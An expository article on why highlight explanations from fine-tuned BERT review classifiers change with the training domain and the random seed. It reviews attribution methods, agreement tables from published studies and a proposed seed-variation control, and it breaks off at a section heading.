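# Why highlight explanations from text classifiers change when the training data comes from a different distribution

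## Highlight explanations and training distributions

A highlight explanation marks the few words in a text that mattered most, by some measure of importance, to a classifier's prediction, such as whether a product review is positive or negative, or which topic a news story covers. Research papers also call it a "rationale". Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that people use these explanations to look for errors and bias in a model and to decide how far to rely on its output.

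A highlight explanation describes a particular trained model, and that model depends on the examples it was trained on. Two classifiers trained on different collections of reviews can both classify a sentence as positive and still produce different highlights for it. The difference may come from what each model learned, from the procedure that computes the highlights, or from randomness in training.

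### From a review to a highlight

*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022), the central study of the subject, includes the example "Work great and sound good", a customer review from Amazon's musical instruments category. The study's Amazon classifiers label each review as negative, neutral or positive.

Each classifier starts as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in a large body of text. This pretraining gives the network a general command of English but doesn't teach it to label reviews. To fine-tune it for that task, Chrysostomou and Aletras add a small classification layer and adjust the weights on labelled reviews from a single domain, meaning a source of text with its own distribution of words and labels. They pass over the training set three times and repeat the procedure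 with five seeds, numbers that fix random choices in training such as the new layer's initial weights and the order of the examples. All the models start from the same pretrained weights, so a model for instrument reviews differs from one for grocery reviews only because of the fine-tuning data and the seed.

The fine-tuned model first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The five words here give five tokens, but an unusual brand name would break into several. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers in which they influence one another. It then outputs a probability for each label. Suppose these are 0.01 for negative, 0.04 for neutral and 0.95 for positive, so the model predicts "positive". These numbers, like the scores below, are invented.

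Next, an attribution method gives each token an importance score for that prediction. This produces a list of scores $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, for example 0.08 for "work", 0.17 for "great", 0.02 for "and", 0.31 for "sound" and 0.42 for "good". The last step keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. With $k = 2$, the highlight is "sound good", the phrase to which the real instrument model gave the most importance.

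Studies usually set $k$ as a share of the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras use 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent. Their instrument reviews average 66 tokens, so a 20 percent highlight has about 13. This last step discards the scores, so the reader can't see that "good" outscored "sound" or how close "great" came to being included. Because the length is fixed in advance, the procedure highlights the set share of tokens even in a text where no single token mattered much.

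### How attribution methods score tokens

Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label on input $x$, and $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$.

The simplest method reads importance off the model's attention weights. Inside BERT, these weights set how much each token's vector contributes to the vectors of the next layer. They are positive and sum to one, so they already look like importance scores, and the method takes them as they are:

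$$a_i = \alpha_i$$

BERT computes many sets of such weights, and a study has to choose among them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected, with an older type of network in mind, that a token can also influence the output by routes other than attention. Scaled attention answers part of this worry. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the probability changes when the weight changes slightly:

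$$a_i = \alpha_i \, \frac{\partial p}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

A token with a large weight now scores low if the prediction hardly responds to that weight.

Input times gradient applies the same idea to the embeddings:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient-based explanations are motivated by linear models, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. The gradient is the closest equivalent to a coefficient in a deep network, but it only describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of one variable whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ no importance, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A text classifier that gives its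 label a probability close to 1 can have a similar problem, with gradients near zero even for words that its prediction depends on.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a reference input $x'$, for text usually a row of all-zero embeddings. It collects the gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

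In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to $p(x) - p(x')$. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps are normally enough.

DeepLift, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also works from a reference input. It records how far each unit in the network departs from its value on the reference, and passes these differences backwards, layer by layer, until each input has a contribution $C_i$. The contributions satisfy

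$$\sum_i C_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

where $f$ is the output under explanation. For a unit with a single input, DeepLift replaces the gradient with the ratio of the two differences, $\Delta y / \Delta x$. In the example above that ratio is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ over a step of 2, so DeepLift too credits $x$ with 1. Both methods leave the choice of reference to the user, and the scores depend on it.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random sets of words from the text, run the classifier on each shortened version $z$, and fit a linear model to the resulting probabilities. They choose the weights $w$ that minimise

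$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(p(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros for the words present and absent, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. The weights then serve as importance scores. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) reads one of them in plain terms: a weight of 0.15 on the word "Posting" means that its removal would lower the probability of the label "atheism" from 0.58 to 0.43. That reading is approximate, since the weight comes from a straight-line fit to many deletions at once.

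SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text one at a time. A token's score is the average change in output at the moment it enters, over all possible orders:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B) \big]$$

Here $B$ is the set of tokens that come before $i$ in the given order, and $v$ is the output when only those tokens are present. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 on an empty text, 0.60 on "sound", 0.90 on "good" and 0.95 on "sound good". "Good" adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.375. The score of "sound" is 0.075, and the two scores add up to 0.45, the full rise from the empty text to "sound good". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017)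 proposed these values as a common standard that several existing methods approximate.

Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for ordinary texts, because 66 tokens can be ordered in more than $10^{92}$ ways, so practical methods estimate them. KernelSHAP uses weighted linear regression, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes. GradientSHAP uses gradients at random points between the input and a set of references. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) compares GradientSHAP with seven other methods.

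These definitions can disagree even about a fully understood function. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the reference value for both is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed the example, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

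All these methods explain a classifier that takes the whole text as input. A select-then-predict model instead has one part that selects tokens and another that predicts the label from only those tokens. The highlight is therefore exactly the second part's input, but it doesn't show why those tokens were selected.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. "Sound good" is a plausible highlight for the instrument review because most readers would pick those words. It is faithful only if the prediction depended on them. If the classifier labels nearly every short review positive regardless of its words, the highlight is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi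 and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers compare a model's highlights with those marked by human annotators, or ask people for their opinion, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. Faithfulness has no such reference to compare against, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. Researchers usually measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness instead, which track the model's confidence when only the highlighted tokens are kept and when they are removed, respectively. Chrysostomou and Aletras ran no human evaluation because, they argued, it would assess only plausibility.

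The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters when two models produce different highlights for the same review. A reader will often find one highlight more plausible, but both can be faithful accounts of their models, because the two classifiers may have learned to use different words.

### How training distributions differ

A training set is a sample from a distribution, which specifies how often each combination of text and label occurs in a given source. For the instrument review "Work great and sound good", a classifier fine-tuned on instrument reviews is an in-domain model, and one fine-tuned on reviews from Amazon's pantry category is an out-of-domain model. The terms depend on both the model and the text, so the pantry model would be the in-domain model for a pantry review.

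Word frequencies are the most visible difference between training distributions. "Sound" is a natural word in a review of a guitar cable but, as Chrysostomou and Aletras remark, not a typical one in pantry reviews, so a model trained on pantry reviews has few examples from which to learn what it implies about the label. A change of time period has the same effect as a change of source. Zhao and colleagues mention "covidiot", a word that training data from before 2020 could not have contained.

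The relation between a word and the label can also change while the word stays common. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The word "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The word's meaning does not explain this link, and the link would probably disappear in messages from other sources. A classifier trained on those messages would then have no basis for giving "Posting" any importance.

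Label proportions can also shift. In the training data of Chrysostomou and Aletras, the largest of the three classes makes up 93.6 percent of the digital music reviews and 86.7 percent of the instrument reviews. A model trained on the music reviews can therefore have a stronger bias towards that class before any particular word affects its prediction.

Real pairs of domains differ in all of these ways and in others. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has 6,920 training examples, which are sentences from film reviews averaging 17 tokens. The Yelp set has 476,000 restaurant reviews for training, averaging 154 tokens. If a model trained on Yelp and one trained on the Treebank highlight different words in the same sentence, vocabulary is only one possible reason.

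### Fixed text and fixed model

Researchers use two experimental designs to study what happens to highlights outside the training domain. The designs are easy to confuse, partly because Chrysostomou and Aletras use both in one paper and call both "out-of-domain".

In a fixed-text design, the experimenter gives the same text to models trained on different data and compares the highlights. In an appendix, Chrysostomou and Aletras score the tokens of each test text with an in-domain model and an out-of-domain model, using the same attribution method for both. They then measure how well the two rankings correlate and what share of the highlighted tokens they have in common. Because the text is identical, any change in the highlight comes from the model, the method or chance. The experimenter can estimate the effect of chance by training a second model on the same data with a new seed. The method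 can contribute even when it is applied identically to both models. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different DeepLift scores. The comparison is clearest when both models predict the same label, because otherwise the two highlights explain different predictions.

In the fixed-model design, researchers train one model and compute explanations for its predictions on several sets of texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras use this design for their main results. For instance, they fine-tune a model on Yelp and explain its predictions on Yelp reviews and two sets of film reviews. Zhao and colleagues use it to compare periods, training a classifier on digital music reviews written up to May 2016 and computing explanations for reviews from that period and two later ones, the last of which ends in September 2018. Here highlights may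 differ simply because the texts contain different words. "Delicious" can be the top token in a pantry review but not in an instrument review that lacks the word, even though the model is the same. The design suits the practical question of whether the explanations of a model already in use stay faithful on new kinds of text, but it cannot show whether other training data would have led to a different highlight for the same sentence.

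## The same sentence explained by models trained on different data

Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT-base on six review datasets in two groups of three. The first group contains the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, IMDB film reviews and Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative. The second contains Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods, labelled positive, negative or neutral. Each group has two similar domains (film reviews in the first, music products in the second) and a more distant third, so the researchers could see what happens as the domain shifts by degrees.

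Models within a group share a set of labels, so any of them can label any text in the group. This gives six pairs of models, and each pair's explanations can be compared on texts from either of its two domains, which makes twelve comparisons. The study covers five attribution methods (attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift) and uses random scores as a baseline.

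### Four highlighted sentences

Chrysostomou and Aletras show the highlights that scaled attention produces for all three models in the group on four short reviews. In "Work great and sound good", scaled attention gives most importance to "sound good" for the instrument and digital music models, and to "Work great" for the pantry model. In the pantry review "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend", it highlights "delicious" for the pantry model, and "good" and "would recommend" for both music-related models.

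The other two examples come from the film and restaurant group. In the Treebank sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the two film models give high scores to "funny", while the Yelp model gives a high score to "behavior". In the other example, a Yelp reviewer calls a kouign-amann, a Breton butter cake, "so amazing" and a "must taste". The Yelp model highlights "must taste", while both film models rank "amazing" first.

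Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that an out-of-domain model's highlights are mostly terms present in its own training domain. That fits the pantry model, which had little chance to learn about "sound good", and the music models, which had little chance to learn about "delicious". It fits "behavior" less well, because a film reviewer could easily use that word too. The researchers consider it more relevant to restaurant reviews than to film reviews, but they give no word counts. They also chose which few examples to show and scored them all with one method. The examples show that models trained on different domains can highlight different words in the same sentence, but they don't show how often this happens.

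### Agreement across whole test sets

The study's appendix reports token agreement, the share of highlighted tokens that two models have in common on the same text. The table gives the average agreement when highlights cover 10 percent of each text. Each row compares the model trained on the text's own domain with a model trained on another domain.

| Text from | Other model trained on | Random | Attention | Scaled attention | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLift |
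|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | IMDB | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Treebank | Yelp | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| IMDB | Treebank | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Yelp | Treebank | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Digital music | Instruments | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
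| Digital music | Pantry | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Pantry | Digital music | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Pantry | Instruments | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Instruments | Digital music | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Instruments | Pantry | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

In an instrument review of average length, a 10 percent highlight covers about seven tokens. With scaled attention, the highlights from the instrument model and the pantry model share roughly three tokens. With integrated gradients they share about five. Two random highlights would share about one.

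Across the twelve comparisons, agreement ranges from 0.16 to 0.46 for scaled attention and from 0.56 to 0.69 for integrated gradients. The choice of attribution method therefore affects agreement more than the choice of domains does, partly because of how the methods compute their scores. The highlights in the four printed sentences come from a method that makes the effect look large. Integrated gradients would probably have given more similar highlights for the same models.

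DeepLift has the lowest agreement, from 0.11 to 0.33. For the two music-related models, its agreement is slightly below the random baseline (0.11 against 0.13 on instrument reviews). The gap is larger at a highlight length of 20 percent (0.16 against 0.21). Unrelated scores would agree at about the random level, so agreement below that level suggests that DeepLift tends to assign high scores to different tokens in the two models.

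The random baseline is close to the highlight length because a random highlight of 10 percent will contain, on average, 10 percent of any other highlight. It rises to 0.17 on Amazon reviews, probably because many of them are only a few words long and a highlight has to contain at least one token. A simple correction puts all rows on the same footing. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $R$ the random one, then

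$$\frac{A - R}{1 - R}$$

is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical highlights. The corrected figures run from 0.07 to 0.35 for scaled attention and from 0.51 to 0.63 for integrated gradients, so the gap between the two methods remains.

The models agree less on shorter highlights. In a short Treebank sentence, a 2 percent highlight is presumably a single token. If so, agreement is the share of sentences in which both models rank the same token first. With scaled attention, the Treebank and IMDB models agree on the top token in 26 percent of sentences, and the Treebank and Yelp models in 11 percent. With integrated gradients, the shares are 55 and 49 percent. So with either method, a model trained on restaurant reviews will often pick a different word as the most important in a film review than a model trained on film reviews.

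Some of this disagreement may arise because the two models predict different labels. Chrysostomou and Aletras do not report limiting the comparison to texts that both models label the same way. On Treebank sentences, the in-domain model scores 90.1 and the Yelp model 86.8 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights each label equally. Because the test set has almost equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, these scores should be close to plain accuracy, which implies error rates of about 10 and 13 percent. With only two labels, the models disagree on a sentence when exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at least about 3 percent of sentences and at most about 23 percent.

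Training data can also change the length of a highlight, which a fixed highlight length hides. The study includes HardKuma, a select-then-predict model that learns how many tokens to select. On Treebank sentences, it selects 56.8 percent of the tokens when trained on the Treebank and 14.1 percent when trained on Yelp. The size of this gap is very uncertain, because the Treebank model's percentage has a standard deviation of 26.2 points across five training runs. The Amazon models vary less between runs. On pantry reviews, the pantry model selects 18.9 percent of tokens and the digital music model 27.8 percent, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 3.6 points.

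High agreement isn't a sign of a good highlight either. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested whether a second classifier could predict the label in a new domain from the tokens each method highlighted. Scaled attention and DeepLift, whose rankings agreed least across training domains, gave the best classifiers, while integrated gradients had the highest agreement and did poorly even in-domain. The researchers had expected the opposite. On the Treebank, a classifier that received only the top 20 percent of tokens scored 87.7 with scaled attention and 76.8 with integrated gradients. They infer that a low correlation between models indicates less reliance on spurious patterns in the training data. But low agreement can't by itself support this inference, because random scores have the lowest correlation of all and that doesn't make them good highlights.

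### Closer domains do not always agree more

If highlights reflect what a model learned from its domain, models from similar domains should agree more. The results for the film and restaurant group fit this expectation. On Treebank sentences, scaled attention highlights from the in-domain model agree at 0.32 with those from the IMDB model and 0.19 with those from the Yelp model. On IMDB reviews, the figures are 0.29 with the Treebank model and 0.21 with the Yelp model. Attention and DeepLift show the same order. Integrated gradients shows it on Treebank sentences but not on IMDB reviews, where both out-of-domain models agree with the in-domain model at 0.61.

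The Amazon group mostly contradicts the expectation that models trained on related products agree more. On instrument reviews, scaled attention gives an agreement of 0.24 with the digital music model and 0.40 with the pantry model, and the other four methods also give higher agreement with the pantry model. On digital music reviews, scaled attention gives an agreement of 0.36 with the pantry model and 0.29 with the instrument model, and only plain attention gives higher agreement with the instrument model. The two music-related models agree on "Work great and sound good" while the pantry model differs, which is the opposite of the average result for instrument reviews.

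Chrysostomou and Aletras compared complete token rankings and found that plain attention correlates more strongly between models trained on close domains (0.68 for the Treebank and IMDB models, 0.58 for the Treebank and Yelp models). They suggested that it might indicate how far a domain has shifted. Correlations for scaled attention varied widely, and they couldn't interpret why these were weak between the two music-related domains but strong between pantry and instruments. Their suggestion about plain attention doesn't hold for the top-ranked tokens. On instrument reviews, the pantry model shares more highlighted tokens with the instruments model than the digital music model does, at all three highlight lengths in the appendix.

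The two music domains may not be close to each other. A guitar cable and a jar of sauce, unlike a digital album, are both physical goods, and their reviewers may share vocabulary about price and quality. Label proportions could also matter, since digital music has the largest share of positive reviews.

A model's performance on the other domain is also a poor guide to agreement. On instrument reviews, the pantry model has higher agreement and a higher macro F1 (64.5 against 61.2) than the digital music model. On IMDB reviews, however, the Yelp model outperforms the Treebank model (88.6 against 84.3) but has lower agreement. For scaled attention, the better-performing out-of-domain model has the higher agreement in only two of the six test sets.

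Agreement depends more on which two models are compared than on which of their two domains the text comes from. The instrument and pantry models agree at 0.40 on instrument reviews and 0.46 on pantry reviews, and the Treebank and Yelp models agree at 0.19 and 0.18. For scaled attention, no pair's agreement differs by more than 0.06 between its two domains. This suggests that the two models in each pair differ in a stable way, but that difference could come from their training domains or from random choices in training.

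### Models retrained on the same data

The agreement tables don't show how well two models trained on the same data with different seeds agree, although Chrysostomou and Aletras trained with five seeds per domain. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether an agreement of 0.40 between an instrument model and a pantry model is low. If two instrument models also agreed at 0.40, the change of domain might have had no effect on agreement.

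A year earlier, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, had measured agreement between models trained on the same data. They used four pretrained encoders (networks that turn tokens into vectors), which were BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same type) and a smaller version of each. The four tasks were classifying the sentiment of financial headlines, Treebank sentences and IMDB reviews, and identifying a person's profession from a biography. For each encoder and task, they trained two models that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the encoder. They then compared the top 25 percent of tokens in the two models' explanations, using texts that both models gave the same label.

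Their score is Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both highlights divided by the number in at least one of them. It is lower than token agreement for the same pair of highlights. When both have the same length, a Jaccard score of $J$ means that they share a fraction

$$\frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

of their tokens, so a score of 0.50 means that two thirds of the tokens coincide. For integrated gradients, Zafar and colleagues found an average of 0.56 over the sixteen combinations, or roughly 72 percent of tokens shared. Individual results ranged from 0.35, for RoBERTa on financial headlines, to 0.82, for the smaller version of BERT on IMDB reviews. KernelSHAP averaged 0.65 and plain gradients 0.68. A new set of starting weights for a small part of the network was thus enough to change about a quarter of the highlighted tokens.

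They also compared each trained model with an "untrained" one, in which they replaced the weights above the encoder with random values. If highlights reflect what a model learned about its task, those from two trained models should agree much more with each other than with those from an untrained model. For KernelSHAP, agreement was 0.65 between trained models and 0.29 between trained and untrained ones. The difference was small for integrated gradients (0.56 against 0.50), and there was none for plain gradients. Even on the untrained models, deleting tokens in order of importance score changed the prediction sooner than deleting them at random.

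The "untrained" model keeps the trained model's encoder and only its top layers are random, so some overlap is unsurprising. But the overlap also affects how to interpret the domain comparisons. Two models can agree on a highlight because they share an encoder and an attribution method, even if they haven't learned the same thing about the labels. This may partly explain the agreement of 0.61 between the Treebank and IMDB models under integrated gradients.

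Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, repeated both tests with whole sentences in place of tokens. On IMDB reviews, highlighted sentences overlapped more than highlighted tokens did between two models trained on the same data, and less between a trained and an untrained model. The trained and untrained models had no highlighted sentence in common in almost half of the reviews. The random seed appears to have more effect on which words within a sentence are highlighted than on which sentence is highlighted. Highlighting whole sentences helps little with short reviews, since many of them are a single sentence.

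### Same labels, different computations

Two models can predict the same labels but compute them differently, so their highlights may differ even if the attribution method is sound. Zafar, Donini and colleagues describe their retrained models as almost functionally equivalent because the models predict the same label for the vast majority of texts. On that view, a changed highlight counts against the attribution method.

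*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that a classifier's labels place almost no constraint on its gradients. The proof starts with a classifier that predicts "positive" whenever its score is above zero, and any unrelated smooth function $g$ with values between −1 and 1. A new classifier has the score $g + 2$ wherever the original predicts "positive" and $g - 2$ wherever it predicts "negative", so it predicts the same label everywhere. Adding a constant doesn't change a slope, so the new classifier's gradients are those of $g$, except in a thin strip near the boundary between the labels, where the score has to cross zero. The labels therefore place almost no constraint on highlights that depend on gradients either.

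This proof shows what is possible, but an ordinary training run would not produce such an extreme case. Black and colleagues did find large differences in practice, though not on text. On German Credit, a table of loan applicants, neural networks of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. Disagreement between seeds may therefore reflect real differences between models, which are due to chance only in the sense that the training data didn't cause them.

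### How large seed variation is

Zafar, Donini and colleagues had only two models per task, so they could not show how highlights vary over many seeds. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times on the same 8,000 newspaper articles to separate news from opinion. The seed set the starting weights of the classification layers, the order of the articles and which units training temporarily switched off to prevent overfitting. The 100 most accurate models scored between 95.4 and 96.6 percent, too close for the researchers to prefer one over another.

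They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer until every token has a share. The scores from different models had a correlation of only about 0.15 on one news text of 49 tokens and about 0.42 on another of 51 tokens. Two texts are too few to estimate a typical value, but they show that the effect of the seed differs between texts.

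For one news article printed as an example, two seeds gave highlights made up mainly of punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the highlight from a third seed covered the parties, the government and the European Union. All three models correctly predicted "news". A reader might conclude from either of the first two highlights that the classifier relies on style, but from the third that it relies on subject matter. The contrast is at least as striking as the one between "Work great" and "sound good", even though the training data did not change.

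Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, asked what makes explanations vary more or less across random seeds. For each task, they fine-tuned 200 models, kept a set of models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and explained only texts for which all of those models predicted the same label. They then correlated each model's token scores with the average scores of the other models.

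One task was artificial, with ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. All the models learned it perfectly, and their explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the importance on the name. Shuffling the words lowered the correlation slightly. It fell more, to around 0.7 for the "James" class, when the researchers replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified that class. A method that scores the words in a text cannot mark a missing one. These correlations are with an average, so they overstate how similar two individual models are and need converting before comparison with the earlier study. If the scores of many models all correlate with one another at $r$, each correlates with the average of the rest at about $\sqrt{r}$, so 0.7 corresponds to about 0.5 between two models.

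On real texts, explanations varied less between seeds when the models separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts than when they separated news from opinion. The researchers attribute this to the more distinctive vocabulary of the two sciences, although the texts also differed in length and language. Vocabulary is a plausible cause because when a few words are enough to determine the label, every seed leads to a model that uses them. If many words each carry weak evidence, models trained from different seeds can rely on different combinations. In a review such as "Work great and sound good", either phrase is enough to make the label "positive", so either could receive most of the importance.

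In contrast to these results, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports much steadier rankings. It compares five models fine-tuned on Treebank sentences with different seeds, and measures a token's importance by the attention it receives, averaged over the whole network. The token rankings had a mean correlation of 0.956 across seeds, and 14.5 percent of neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order. The test used ten sentences, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. The measure may also have raised the correlation, because averaged attention captures much that the models inherit from the same pretraining, and brief fine-tuning may leave most of it unchanged.

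Explanations can also differ because the models are of different types. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared linear models, models built from decision trees, and neural networks on 24 datasets, mostly tables of numbers and categories. Using only inputs on which the models made the same prediction, it measured the correlation between the rankings that SHAP gave to their features. In the three-way comparison, the correlation was 0.827 between linear models, 0.717 between tree models, and 0.552 between neural networks. The correlation between neural networks and models of the other two types was only slightly lower, at 0.509.

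Thackshanaramana's main conclusion, that the type of model determines the explanation, rests largely on the contrast between trees and linear models. Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one test, retraining a tree model on the same data with a new seed gave a correlation of 1.000, but the software's usual default settings don't randomly select rows or features, so the new seed probably changed nothing. The low agreement among neural networks is more relevant to text classifiers such as BERT. It is further evidence, though from a different kind of data, that retraining alone can account for much of the disagreement between two networks.

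### Subtracting seed variation

To find out what a change of domain contributes, an experimenter can train several models on each domain and compare agreement within domains with agreement across them. Call the domains A and B. Suppose that a model trained on A with a random seed highlights token $i$ with probability $p_i$, that a model trained on B does so with probability $q_i$, and that every highlight has $k$ tokens. On a given text, the expected agreement is

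$$S_A = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S_B = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i q_i^2, \qquad C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i q_i$$

for two A models, two B models, and one of each. The domain effect is the average agreement within domains minus the agreement across them:

$$\frac{S_A + S_B}{2} - C = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero only if each token is as likely to be highlighted in one domain as in the other, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The agreement expected between two random highlights doesn't inflate it, because that agreement is in both terms on the left.

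Invented numbers for "Work great and sound good" show the calculation. The highlights have two tokens, so each row adds up to 2.

| Training domain | Work | great | and | sound | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Pantry | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Two instrument models share 0.77 of their highlighted tokens on average, two pantry models share 0.59, and an instrument model and a pantry model share 0.41. The average within domains is 0.68, so the domain effect is 0.68 − 0.41 = 0.27. The difference in training data explains only part of the cross-domain disagreement of 1 − 0.41 = 0.59, because more than half of it, 0.32, would have appeared between models trained on the same reviews.

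Both same-domain figures are necessary. Here the pantry models vary more across seeds than the instrument models do. Using only the instrument models as the control would give an effect of 0.77 − 0.41 = 0.36, which counts some of the pantry models' seed variation as an effect of the domain.

Five seeds per domain give ten pairs within each domain and 25 across. These 45 comparisons are not independent, because each model takes part in nine of them. One way to test the result is to divide the ten models into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and calculate the difference for each. If the real division by domain gives the largest difference, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 126, or about 0.8 percent. The experimenter should also use only texts to which all ten models give the same label, though the result then describes the texts on which models agree most easily.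 The results of Loncour and colleagues imply that the seed control has to come from those same texts, since a figure from another task could be far too high or too low.

The agreement tables of Chrysostomou and Aletras have no such control, but the results of Zafar, Donini and colleagues allow a rough comparison for integrated gradients. For BERT on Treebank sentences, they report a Jaccard score of 0.53 between models trained on the same data, which corresponds to a token agreement of about 0.69 at a highlight length of 25 percent. At 20 percent, Chrysostomou and Aletras report 0.67 between the Treebank and IMDB models and 0.62 between the Treebank and Yelp models. After correcting for chance, which also adjusts for the different highlight lengths, agreement is 0.59 between models trained on the same data, 0.59 between the Treebank and IMDB models, and 0.52 between the Treebank and Yelp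 models. On IMDB reviews, agreement is about 0.72 between models trained on the same data, 0.61 between the IMDB and Treebank models, and 0.60 between the IMDB and Yelp models.

These figures come from different experiments, so the differences between them are not proper estimates of a domain effect. Zafar, Donini and colleagues changed only the starting weights of the top layers, used another formula to turn gradients into token scores, and left out texts with conflicting labels. The figures still make it plausible that, with integrated gradients, seed variation accounts for most of the disagreement between models trained on different review domains, and perhaps for nearly all of the disagreement between two film models. Agreement across domains is much lower with scaled attention, and neither study reports how closely models trained on the same data agree under that method.

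None of these later studies repeats the swap of review domains with a larger language model. The closest measurement is in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026), which compares how much attention each token receives in different general language models over 850 documents. These models weren't fine-tuned to classify reviews, and their attention isn't an explanation of a label. Pairs that differed only in their pretraining seed agreed at 0.82, while pairs from different laboratories, with different training data and tokenizers, agreed at 0.76. According to the paper, the two levels aren't directly comparable because the seed comparisons used longer documents.

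## How word statistics in the training data set a word's importance

Training data affects a highlight through the weights that a model learns from it. This is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which has a single weight for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in a text and a constant $b$:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is in the text and 0 if it isn't, so each word in the text adds $w_i$ to the score $s$. The classifier predicts "positive" when $s$ is above zero. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLift and the Shapley value all return $w_i$ for each of these words when they explain $s$, as long as any reference input they need is an empty text. When the prediction is negative, each word contributes $-w_i$ to the prediction.

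The choice among these methods doesn't change the highlight here. The random seed rarely changes it either, because the usual ways of fitting a linear classifier produce the same weights each time. Two such classifiers can highlight different words in the same text only if they learned different weights.

### Weights from word counts

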